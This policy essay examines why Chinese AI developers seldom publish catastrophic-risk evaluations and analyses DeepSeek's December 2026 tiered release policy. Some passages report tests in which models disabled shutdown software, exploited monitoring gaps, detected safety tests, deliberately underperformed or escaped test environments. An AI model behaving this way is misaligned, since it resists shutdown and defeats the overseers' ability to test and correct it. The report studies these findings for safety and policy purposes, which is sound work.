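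Tang had some reason for the change. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that month that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then appeared to have caught up on benchmarks seven days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol. But the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 concluded in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it hadn't quite caught up, and Kimi K3's poor results in the British and American cyber tests support that view. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

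scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model m months behind the leader can complete tasks 1/2^(m/4) as long. The table assumes that the leading model can complete a task that would take a skilled person 24 hours.

| Lag behind the leader | Length of task the trailing model can handle |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 5 hours |
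| 6 months | 8.5 hours |
| 4 months | 12 hours |
| 1 month | 20 hours |

A developer can reasonably say that its model is in a different class from the leader if it is nine months behind, but not if it is one month behind. The differences in the table are less exact than they look, because the doubling time is a rough average for software, and biology or persuasion may progress at a different pace.

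A steady lag doesn't keep a model safe either. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a developer that stays nine months behind will still release a model next year that can handle tasks eight times as long as this year's model can. If a leading closed model becomes able to carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, an open model with the same lag could do so nine months later. Those nine months would help defenders prepare, but after that anyone could download a model capable of the attack.

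When American companies reserve their strongest models for approved users, Chinese developers have a weaker case that criminals already have access to something better. The best model a criminal can get may well be an open Chinese one, even if it is months behind the best American models. ChinaTalk pointed out that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 after Mythos without any obvious official scrutiny. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model at the time, so the existence of better models elsewhere was no longer an adequate reason for Zhipu to ignore the risk.

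China's government seems to adjust its AI policy in a similar way. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that since 2017 Beijing has alternated between promoting AI and controlling it, depending partly on how strong it thinks China is compared with its rivals. If developers think the same way, they will probably become more cautious as they catch up.

### Do developers act on these beliefs?

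Scientists the state respects have warned about catastrophic risk, in China and in Chinese, but this doesn't prove that managers share their concern. Scientists gain standing by raising a danger, while managers who act on it have to delay a product. The two groups overlap, since Tang is both a professor and a founder, so managers at the leading start-ups have probably heard the scientists' arguments. ChinaTalk's Lily Ottinger noticed the related problem that the people with enough expertise to advise the government on frontier AI also have a stake in the race to develop it.

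The leading developers' behaviour suggests that they don't dismiss the risks outright. If the press report about DeepSeek's private tests for self-replication and hacking in 2025 is right, the company took those dangers seriously enough to look for them. MiniMax warned investors about deceptive models before it listed in Hong Kong. Disbelief may still be common at the other companies, or among the engineers who write the reports, but hardly any of them have expressed it publicly.

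Developers' belief that their models lagged behind explains more. Chinese models were well behind for most of the years since 2021, and a developer could sincerely believe that a dangerous-capability evaluation would find nothing important. If this belief kept companies from discussing the risks, we would expect them to start as they caught up. Zhipu and MiniMax did so in August and December 2026, but the timing fits the advertising motive just as well.

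This explanation is harder to apply to V4. By April 2026 DeepSeek was releasing one of the world's strongest open models. A company relying on the lag would have wanted to know whether V4's programming skill also made it good at cyberattacks. If it didn't, the company could have published that reassuring result.

Several companies seem to believe sincerely in openness. ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider considers the heads of Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot "genuinely ideologically committed to open source", and notes that they don't sell chips or other products whose sales would benefit from free models. DeepSeek argues in its policy that open weights let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews. Inspection works better when outsiders know what the developer has already tested, so a company acting on this belief would have published its results with V4.

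## Are Chinese safety teams too small to do the work?

DeepSeek may have had no results on catastrophic risk to publish with V4 because it had too few people to produce them. Under this explanation, Chinese developers lack the biologists, security researchers, spare computing power and outside testers needed to evaluate dangerous capabilities, so they run only the content tests they know how to run. Their model reports would then leave out catastrophic risks even if managers took those risks seriously and were happy to publish results.

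This is plausible but hard to check, because developers rarely publish the size of their safety teams.

### Evidence on team sizes

Zhipu appears to be the only one of the nine companies that has given a headcount. The Future of Life Institute asks companies how many technical staff work mainly on AI safety research. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Zhipu named its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, said they had 20 to 30 technical staff, and declined to describe their work. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, it named a single "Safety Center" with ten or more technical staff.

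Zhipu probably didn't lose half its safety researchers between the two figures. The earlier one may have included people whom the later one left out, because a post-training team turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and much of that work has little to do with safety. Zhipu described the Safety Center's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and filtering requests, and listed no longer-term research when the survey asked about it. The company could therefore have ten safety specialists and nobody working on biological weapons risks.

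Some of those ten may also be busy with daily operations. Zhipu told the institute that it keeps a round-the-clock duty roster for safety incidents. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each.

Zhipu told the survey that it had an internal plan for keeping AGI safe and controllable, but hadn't published it because the field was developing quickly and the solutions were still uncertain. It didn't mention a shortage of staff, although it had an obvious chance to. This is only one answer about one document, but Chinese developers rarely give their own reasons for not publishing something about severe risk.

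ByteDance has a much larger department with "safety" in its name. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a top-level unit that grew out of a data team founded in 2023. Its work includes finding and cleaning training data, generating synthetic data and checking quality. KrASIA's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* puts the data organisation at around 1,000 people. They are clearly not all safety staff, and neither article gives the number who test models for danger.

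A reposted advertisement for a *Model Safety Analyst* at ByteDance gives some idea of what a safety job there involves. The analyst follows AI safety research, designs evaluations and uses the results to improve models. ByteDance accepts degrees in subjects such as journalism, law and international relations as well as computer science. Someone with one of these degrees could write good questions about hate speech or disinformation but would need help to judge instructions for growing a virus. The advertisement doesn't show whether ByteDance filled the job.

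There is even less evidence for the other companies. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with safety work in both the Qwen team and the group's security team, but neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered its latest survey. In an early report, DeepSeek mentioned twenty people writing safety test cases, mostly on content. Author lists don't help much. In its V3 report of December 2024, DeepSeek sorts contributors into research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance, and a safety researcher could be in any of these groups.

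| Developer | Evidence on safety staff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 20–30 technical staff in 2025, "10+" in 2026 | Self-reported, probably with different definitions |
| ByteDance | A data and safety unit of around 1,000 | Mostly data work |
| DeepSeek | Twenty people writing test cases for an early model | Old, and mainly about content |
| Alibaba | A Qwen team and a group security team | No headcount |
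| Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun | No headcount found | A missing figure doesn't mean a missing team |

The large companies employ some relevant specialists. Tencent's Keen Security Lab remotely hacked a Tesla in 2016, and people with those skills could test whether a model helps attackers. Internet companies would find it harder to staff biology testing with their own employees.

### Comparison with Western laboratories

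Figures for Western companies are only a little better. OpenAI and Anthropic named several safety teams in the institute's survey but gave no headcounts, so Zhipu disclosed more on this question than either. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gives a rough estimate made from outside the companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises Olson's column, puts the total at about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three.

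Olson's figures come to about 3.4% of the workforce. A start-up with 600 to 900 employees would reach the same share with a safety team of 20 to 30, so Zhipu's earlier figure may not be unusual for a company of its size. But total numbers matter more than share here, because a team of 200 has room for a virologist, a chemist and several people who break into computer networks. With only ten people, a company has to prioritize, and it will probably put them on the work needed to keep its chatbot online.

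xAI is an awkward case for the staffing account. If Olson's estimate is right, it has fewer full-time safety specialists than Zhipu, yet its August 2025 model card for Grok 4 reported scores on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute found large gaps in xAI's testing and no sign of a meaningful safety team. Some staff may have left between the model card and the count, and xAI has far more money than a Chinese start-up. Even so, a company doesn't seem to need a large team to run and publish the simpler tests.

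### A cheap test and an expensive one

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but they don't give instructions for an attack. An engineer downloads the set, has the model answer every question, and compares the answers with the key. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

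The computing would cost about $20 if the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each question, or about 7.3 million in total. This estimate uses MiniMax's advertised price for its M2.5 model of a dollar for an hour at 100 tokens a second, which is 360,000 tokens per dollar. An engineer might need a day or two to set up the run, and could repeat it on the next model in an afternoon.

A shortage of computing power can't explain why a company skips a test this small. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens in one week on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. That is roughly 56 million tokens a second, so the entire WMDP run would use about as many tokens as the model processed there in an eighth of a second. Generating tokens takes more computing power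 than reading them, so the comparison is somewhat too favourable, but not by enough to matter.

WMDP works best as a screening test. A model that scores low doesn't know the basics and is unlikely to guide anyone through the difficult parts, but a high score doesn't show whether a model could help a novice.

Answering that question takes an experiment in which researchers randomly assign half of a group of novices to work with the model and the internet, and the other half with the internet alone. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and specialists grade the work without knowing who had the model. OpenAI published an early version in January 2024 with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. People who used GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

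Such studies need many participants because most novices fail whatever help they get. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor of 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect an increase in success from 10% to 20%, researchers need 196 people in each group, or about 400 in total. If the model doubles success from 2% to 4%, they need more than 2,200 in total.

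There seems to be no published price for a study like this, but assumed rates give a rough budget. Paying 400 novices $30 an hour for ten hours each would cost $120,000. Paying experts $150 an hour to spend an hour grading each person's work would add $60,000. Three specialists, each paid $15,000 a month, would spend four months designing the tasks and analysing the results, for another $180,000. The total, without any laboratory work, is $360,000, about 18,000 times the computing bill for WMDP. Wages in China may be lower.

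That would still be only about 0.14% of the $253 million MiniMax spent on research and development in 2025. It is harder to find people who can design the tasks safely and recognise a dangerous answer, and then to wait months for a result.

A full testing programme would be harder to afford. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the American blog *Astral Codex Ten*, tried to estimate what one would cost a leading laboratory. It put the annual budgets of two non-profit testers, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work itself. That is a thousandth of the $25 billion a training run might cost, but about a tenth of MiniMax's research spending. Chan told Congress in April that Chinese companies, particularly start-ups, had far less capital and computing power than their American competitors.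 Zhipu or MiniMax could therefore sincerely say that it can't afford to test as OpenAI does.

DeepSeek will soon find it hard to argue that it can't afford the work. In October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). Although the money came too late to help with V4, it would pay for a $25 million programme several hundred times over.

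### Buying expertise from outside

Even the largest laboratories get outside help with their evaluations. To test cyber capabilities, Anthropic used 23 private hacking challenges developed with the company Irregular and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines built with Carnegie Mellon University, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The institute's 2026 survey shows how few specialist testers there are. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all named Apollo Research, and OpenAI and Meta both named Irregular and the biosecurity group SecureBio. OpenAI added that METR hadn't directly evaluated GPT-5.5, partly because it lacked the capacity.

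Chinese companies probably have a harder time hiring outside testers. Most are American or British, and several work with their governments, so a contract with a company on the Entity List would be awkward at best. Zhipu told the institute that it had commissioned no independent test of dangerous capabilities before release. This supports the staffing account, though it doesn't show whether Zhipu had tried to find a tester.

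China has researchers who could do the work. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI over the previous six months, including some on misuse in biology and chemistry. Many of the papers came from 11 research groups. Most academics who write such papers have never run an evaluation to a product deadline, but a company could hire them or pay their laboratory.

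Concordia AI is the clearest example of an outside tester that a Chinese company can hire. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Chinese AI* introduces it as a social enterprise in Beijing. It also runs a public monitoring platform, which *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes as the first in China devoted to catastrophic risk. The platform started with models from 15 developers in several countries and covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold.

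DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for the November assessment of its revised V4 Pro, released on 13 August. The company may have hired an outside evaluator because it lacked specialists, or because readers would trust an independent result more than its own. Either way, a company with too few specialists can buy an evaluation of all the main catastrophic risks. The assessment came out fifteen weeks after the model's release, so a developer that wanted such results at launch would have to give the testers early access or delay the launch.

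Other Chinese organisations test models without being commissioned to do so. In 2024 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published SALAD-Bench, a set of safety questions that includes requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes. Chinese developers have therefore had an inexpensive domestic test of how models respond to dangerous requests for at least two years. The laboratory has since tested recent models from several countries against the red and yellow lines in its framework and found that none crossed a red line.

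The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state-linked institute that rated two of fifteen coding models as high risk, widened its safety benchmark in February 2026. The new version covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment dates to February 2025, has been more visible for hosting meetings than for testing models. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, it organised the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about misuse for weapons of mass destruction. Government capacity remains limited in both China and the United States. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found a serious lack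 of specialised staff and tools for evaluating frontier models.

### What small groups have managed

Several of the most informative tests of Chinese models in 2026 came from very small organisations. In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash to test whether the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or manipulate people. Fangcun received no funding or free computing from DeepSeek and used the same public service as any other customer. It finished eight days after the latest version came out.

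Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several respects. But after being warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown, so much of the problem may be how the model interprets unclear instructions. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

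Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, had studied that problem in June. Its founders, Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum, used a misalignment test that Anthropic had developed. They gave Chinese models fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation, and looked for signs that a model had noticed it was being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on this measure, while Chow gives nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. The original April version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored only 17%, which the researchers attributed to weaker reasoning, not better alignment, according to a summary on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

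A single researcher can carry out a broad safety evaluation. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Moonshot's model for misalignment, honesty, persuasion, jailbreak resistance and hazardous knowledge. The audit compared two ways of running the model, one of them without the provider's filter, and ran the same tests on three other companies' models. It was published on 10 August, within weeks of the model's release.

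None of these groups ran a novice study or did laboratory work, and their results call for more caution than a company's own tests with full access would. Evaluation awareness also gives the staffing explanation a little support. Anyone can run a shutdown test, but it takes experience to judge whether a model behaved well because it noticed the test, and a team of ten might reasonably hesitate to publish a number it can't interpret. Question sets like WMDP and counts of refused malicious requests don't have this problem. If one person can run such tests on someone else's model, the developer can too.

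### Start-ups and large companies

In SemiAnalysis's count, the five start-ups published a safety result for 20 of their 317 releases (6.3%), and the four large groups did so for 11 of 540 (2.0%). This is a rough test, but if a shortage of people were the main reason for missing results, the large groups should publish more often than the start-ups, because they can afford more people.

Large companies' percentages may be lower because they release many minor variants. Alibaba in particular publishes Qwen models in many sizes. Nine of the fifteen models in the China Academy's coding test were Qwen models, and two were from DeepSeek.

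Some releases are variants that don't need their own test, which could explain part of the difference between the large groups and the start-ups. For variants to explain all of it, they would have to make up about two-thirds of the large groups' releases and none of the start-ups'. The large groups' total would then fall from 540 to about 174, and their 11 results would match the start-ups' rate of 6.3%. But the start-ups do release variants, including DeepSeek's versions of V4. If a third of the start-ups' releases were variants, nearly four-fifths of the large groups' releases would have to be.

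Even that would only make the two groups equal, and the large companies should be ahead if resources are the deciding factor. Four of China's richest technology companies published about half as many results as five start-ups did, and the number of results doesn't depend on how variants are counted.

The comparison may also depend heavily on Zhipu, which discloses more regularly than the rest and may account for much of the start-ups' lead. The other start-ups may be no better than Alibaba or Tencent. Because the count includes safety results of every kind, it is good evidence that money doesn't determine whether a company publishes simple tests. It is poor evidence about expensive tests, since almost none of the nine companies had published any by September 2026.

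A shortage of staff fits the timing of the results better. Most of the results SemiAnalysis found weren't available by launch, which could happen if a small team didn't have time to finish. But a company that treated the results as an afterthought would also publish them late.

Some of the large Chinese groups may well have tiny safety teams despite being rich. But ByteDance built a data organisation of around 1,000 people when it considered data important. If Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance or Baidu has nobody who can test a model for biological or cyber risk, its managers chose to hire other people, and the staffing account doesn't explain why they made that choice.

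## Did documentation change after Beijing voiced concern about frontier AI?

If managers chose not to hire people who could test for catastrophic risk, pressure from the state might have changed their minds. Chinese leaders and regulators have voiced increasingly specific concerns about advanced AI since at least April 2025. Model reports hardly changed for about seventeen months. Then, between late October and early December 2026, Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and MiniMax all published something about catastrophic risk. This could be a late response to Beijing, but several other pressures on the companies also grew in those months.

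### What Beijing signalled, and how strongly

An official warning puts real pressure on a company only if ignoring it has consequences, and it can shape a model report only if it is specific enough for someone to design a test from it. Until October 2026, none of Beijing's signals met both conditions, because the authoritative ones were vague and the specific ones were voluntary.

| Date | Signal | What developers could learn from it | Cost of ignoring it |
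|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | The leadership wants AI to be controllable | None directly |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Which risks to consider, including loss of control | None directly |
| February 2026 | Wider safety benchmark from the industry ministry's research academy | How officials might measure deception and misuse | A poor score |
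| July 2026 | Reported talks on limiting overseas access to top models | Little they could act on | None yet |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | The leadership's priorities | None directly |
| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Specific failures to guard against | None directly |
| September 2026 | Summit between Xi and Donald Trump | Little about their own documents | None |
| October 2026 | Draft export controls on AI technology | Which transfers abroad may need permission | Possibly the right to export |

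The Politburo, the Communist Party's committee of about two dozen senior leaders, holds regular study sessions, which state media publicise so that lower officials know the leaders' priorities. At the session on AI on 25 April 2025, Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, and said AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". He also pressed for self-reliance in chips and basic software, so a developer could reasonably have thought the main instruction was to catch up with the United States.

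TC260, the committee behind China's content standard, released Framework 2.0 in September 2025. This voluntary guide made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Five months later, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, widened its safety benchmark. The benchmark had slightly more force than a framework because a bad score could embarrass a company. But the academy tests models itself, so it doesn't need developers to publish anything.

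The reported talks about overseas access were a weak signal, because officials may discuss an idea and then drop it. Xi's speech in Shanghai the same month had far more authority. Ministries and companies read such speeches closely for hints of future policy, but no regulator can fine a company for failing to follow one. The September summit affected developers even less directly, since governments would have to turn any understanding into rules before it affected a model report.

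The October proposal was different because it could become binding. It covered 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, said foreigners could still use controlled models through websites, apps and APIs. Beijing wanted closer oversight when a company transfers the technology itself or runs it on servers abroad. The account added that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

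The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was still allowing open model releases but making clear that it could stop them. For companies that depend on open releases, that threat matters far more than a speech.

### Loss of control in Framework 3.0

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is already beginning to improve itself in an accelerating loop. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. One of the framework's five principles is that AI must "always remain under human control". The framework also calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks (灾难性风险).

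The framework also describes how models can misbehave in enough detail that an engineer would know quite precisely what to test for. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, deliberately performed worse after detecting that they were in a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to get a better score. The committee also points out that people can remove an open model's safety mechanisms, and that its developer can't send a fix to every copy.

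But companies don't have to follow the framework, whereas they may have trouble getting a chatbot approved if they ignore the content standard. TC260 wrote the framework with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the internet regulator. Its stated aim is to build consensus on good practice, and its opening principles make innovation the "first priority".

The TC260 framework is also broad. Besides loss of control, it covers false answers, biased algorithms, poor data labelling, robots that injure people, and foreign export controls that cut off chip supplies. A company could improve its content filters and truthfully say it was following part of the framework without testing for any catastrophic risk.

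### Model reports through September 2026

SemiAnalysis counted safety disclosures for releases up to 15 September 2026, the day after Framework 3.0 came out, and found a safety result for only 31 of 857 releases. The count therefore reflects almost entirely what the companies did before the framework's warning.

Earlier signals had little visible effect on DeepSeek. The company published R1's safety appendix on 17 September 2025, two days after Framework 2.0 appeared, but the paper had already been through months of peer review. DeepSeek released V3.2 that December without documenting any safety tests. V4 followed in April 2026, a year after the Politburo session, and its report had no safety section.

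Tencent's announcements show a clearer change. Tencent (2026) released a preview of Hy4 on 28 August, after Xi's speech, and summed it up in one sentence about its size (770 billion parameters, 49 billion active at a time) and context length (more than a million tokens). When Tencent launched the finished model on 4 November, it promised system cards and "a focus on cybersecurity and biological safety" in the opening lines of the announcement. Their placement there suggests Tencent wanted readers to notice these commitments, but it doesn't show what the company tested.

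Zhipu is the main exception to the silence before mid-September. In August it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities. The delay came after Xi's speech but a month before Framework 3.0, so the framework can't have prompted it.

The change after September is harder to measure because nobody has repeated SemiAnalysis's count. The nine companies had released almost three models a week on average, and at that pace they would have released about 33 between 15 September and 4 December. At the old rate of 3.6%, about one of these would have had a safety result. Tencent's safety evaluation card for Hy4 and MiniMax's account of M4 might bring the number to two, but the difference between one and two could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the subjects changed, because these companies had rarely discussed cyberattacks, biology or loss of control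 in connection with a named model.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy in the transparency section of its website. The fullest press account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). The policy covers both downloadable weights and the company's online services, but DeepSeek must approve the two separately, so it could judge a model safe enough to offer online but not safe enough to release for download.

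DeepSeek tests capability, tendency and safeguards separately for each of the four risks. It counts only the safeguards available in the release channel it plans to use, so its server filters don't count when it releases open weights.

DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference points in each area. One is the strongest open-weight model available at the time, and the other is the closed frontier. If c is the new model's level, o the strongest open model's and f the frontier's, the tiers are:

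- **L1:** c < o. DeepSeek may offer the model online and release its weights through its standard procedure.
- **L2:** o ≤ c < f. DeepSeek must compare the remaining risk with its red lines, apply safeguards strictly, consider releasing the model in stages and get explicit approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** c ≥ f. DeepSeek may release the weights only if the red-line analysis finds a safety margin and the company documents it internally. The committee must approve this too, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

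程 reports that for an L2 model, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model is an obvious candidate.

DeepSeek also has to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and record where its uncertainty comes from. It must record both the model's marginal contribution to the risk and its cumulative contribution. Recording the cumulative contribution should help DeepSeek notice when many small increases add up, but the policy sets no limit on the cumulative increase.

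### How a model would pass through the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek wants to release a new open model. The scores below are invented, and DeepSeek may not reduce its judgements to single numbers.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Closed frontier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 62 | 85 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 48 | 55 | 80 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 58 | 66 | L1 |
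| Loss of control | 76 | 60 | 75 | L3 |

The model's average is 61, below the closed frontier's 76.5, but its score for loss of control puts it in L3. DeepSeek therefore can't publish the weights unless it finds a safety margin. If its experts decide there isn't one, the company might still offer the model online, because that is a separate decision.

凤凰网 reports that to release the weights, DeepSeek could hold the launch, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability. If engineers retrained the model to be worse at copying itself and its loss-of-control score fell to 71, that area would then be L2. The ethics committee could approve the release if the red-line analysis was acceptable and the other conditions were met.

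During the month the committee takes to decide, a competitor releases an open model that scores 72 for cyberattacks and 73 for loss of control. DeepSeek's model now scores below the strongest open model in all four areas, so it moves from L2 to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, even though it hasn't changed since the retraining. The tiers measure danger relative to other models, so one company's risky release can make the next company's release easier to approve.

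This also matters for DeepSeek's existing models. In November, Concordia AI placed the revised V4 Pro below the best open-weight models in every area it tested, which would put V4 Pro in L1. But that comparison included GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu hadn't released when V4 Pro came out on 13 August. V4 Pro might therefore have been in a higher tier for cyberattacks on its launch day.

The outcome also depends on whether the tiers compare capability or overall risk. 程 describes L1 as less risky than the strongest open model, while Yicai Global describes it as less capable. V4 Pro's abilities were modest, but jailbreaks often got past its safeguards. V4 Pro would pass easily if DeepSeek compared only capability, but less easily if it compared overall risk.

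### Judgement, approval and licences

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins. There is some reason to rely on judgement, since a score on a hacking benchmark is hard to convert into an estimate of expected harm. But two careful people could set the red line at different levels, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether DeepSeek had moved it.

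The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires the people who test models to be independent of those who manage releases. The committee is less independent because some of its members may work on the product whose launch they are asked to delay.

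According to 程, DeepSeek states that its licences and acceptable-use terms cover the harms in the policy. But the MIT licence it normally uses for its weights contains no such restrictions, so DeepSeek would have to change the licence to forbid dangerous uses. Even that would do little to deter a criminal who had downloaded the weights.

Liu wondered whether companies would keep safety promises that conflicted with their commercial interests. That is a fair question to ask about DeepSeek, because American companies had already weakened some of their promises by July 2026. A company policy is easier to change than a law, and the people who wrote it can usually grant exceptions.

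### What future model cards should contain

The policy could directly change DeepSeek's model reports. The company promises a model card with every general-purpose model and, where appropriate, a technical report. Each card must state the model's version, design, size, licence, intended uses, known limitations and training data sources, and how DeepSeek handled personal information. V4's card already covered most of this in April.

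The new part is a statement confirming that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy. It must name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any outside tests, and give the main conclusions and the reasons for release. Readers should therefore be able to learn why DeepSeek thought a release was safe, even if the full safety-margin analysis stays private.

This is still a promise about future documents. If DeepSeek's next card says only that the company completed an assessment and found the risks acceptable, it will give a conclusion without any measurement. A useful result would identify the test, the model version, the conditions and the score. Concordia AI published several such results in its assessment of V4 Pro, a week before DeepSeek published the policy.

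If DeepSeek did test privately for frontier risks in 2025, as reported, it didn't learn of those risks from Framework 3.0, and the policy changes what it publishes more than what it tests.

### What other companies have disclosed

The other companies' recent disclosures vary a great deal. Some describe a precaution, and others report something a model did.

| Developer | Disclosure since mid-September 2026 | What it provides |
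|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training | A precaution |
| Tencent | Limited Hy4's cyber training data, used outside testers and released a safety evaluation card | Precautions and some testing |
| DeepSeek | Commissioned a test of V4 Pro, then published its policy | Outside results and a company policy |
| MiniMax | Described M4's hacking and its escape from a test environment | Findings without success rates |
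| Alibaba | None found on catastrophic risk | None found |

*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reported that Tencent hoped its limits on cyber training data would reduce the risk of cyberattacks and harmful biological research. Removing hacking material has an obvious connection to cyberattacks but not to biological research. Tencent also worked with two safety companies, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test Hy4 before release, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026). This testing is better evidence of concern than the data filtering alone, because testers can find abilities that the filtering failed to remove.

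Tencent also publicized work that sounds very close to what Framework 3.0 warned about. At Hy4's launch, the company presented the model as preparation for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, according to 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了！* (2026). Working with Tencent's research agent, Hy4 sped up the training of a smaller model with the same design by 20.1%. It also automatically trained a model that beat the official version on several tests.

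Tencent advertised progress towards self-improvement seven weeks after TC260 had called for vigilance about it. Either Tencent saw no conflict, or the warning didn't affect how it sells its models. A 20.1% gain in training speed is very different from AI escaping human control, and companies have ordinary reasons to want faster training.

Alibaba doesn't appear to have published a comparable policy or commissioned an outside assessment. It kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed in November, which reduces the risk of misuse. But Alibaba also has commercial reasons to withhold its best model's weights, so the decision is poor evidence of its views on safety.

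### Stronger models, outside tests and criticism

The simplest alternative to Beijing's influence is that the models became more dangerous. MiniMax wrote about M4 after it had broken out of a test environment, which would have been hard for the company to ignore. Zhipu had also acted when GLM-5.3 turned out to be unusually good at hacking. This explanation fits DeepSeek less well, because V4 Pro was behind the best open models. But DeepSeek may have been preparing for its next model, since a company has little need for L2 and L3 rules unless it expects to build something stronger.

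Outside tests also put pressure on DeepSeek. Stan noted that the American research group FAR.AI had found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards "brittle" in high-risk areas. AsiaOne reported that, besides the shutdown problem, Fangcun AI's October tests showed V4.1 Flash could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. DeepSeek's policy addresses both sets of findings by covering loss of control and requiring tests without server filters.

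SemiAnalysis's October count may have embarrassed the companies. Within weeks, Tencent promised system cards, and DeepSeek has since promised an assessment statement for each new model, the kind of disclosure SemiAnalysis had looked for. The timing fits that explanation, but neither company appears to have mentioned SemiAnalysis, and Tencent may have arranged Hy4's outside tests before the count appeared.

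Chinese developers may also have followed the American companies. 刘 mentions that OpenAI described its risk management on 18 November, and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. These events could have affected when DeepSeek published its policy, but they are less likely to have caused the policy itself, since a company probably needs more than two weeks to design three tiers, set up a committee and agree on 12 pages of text.

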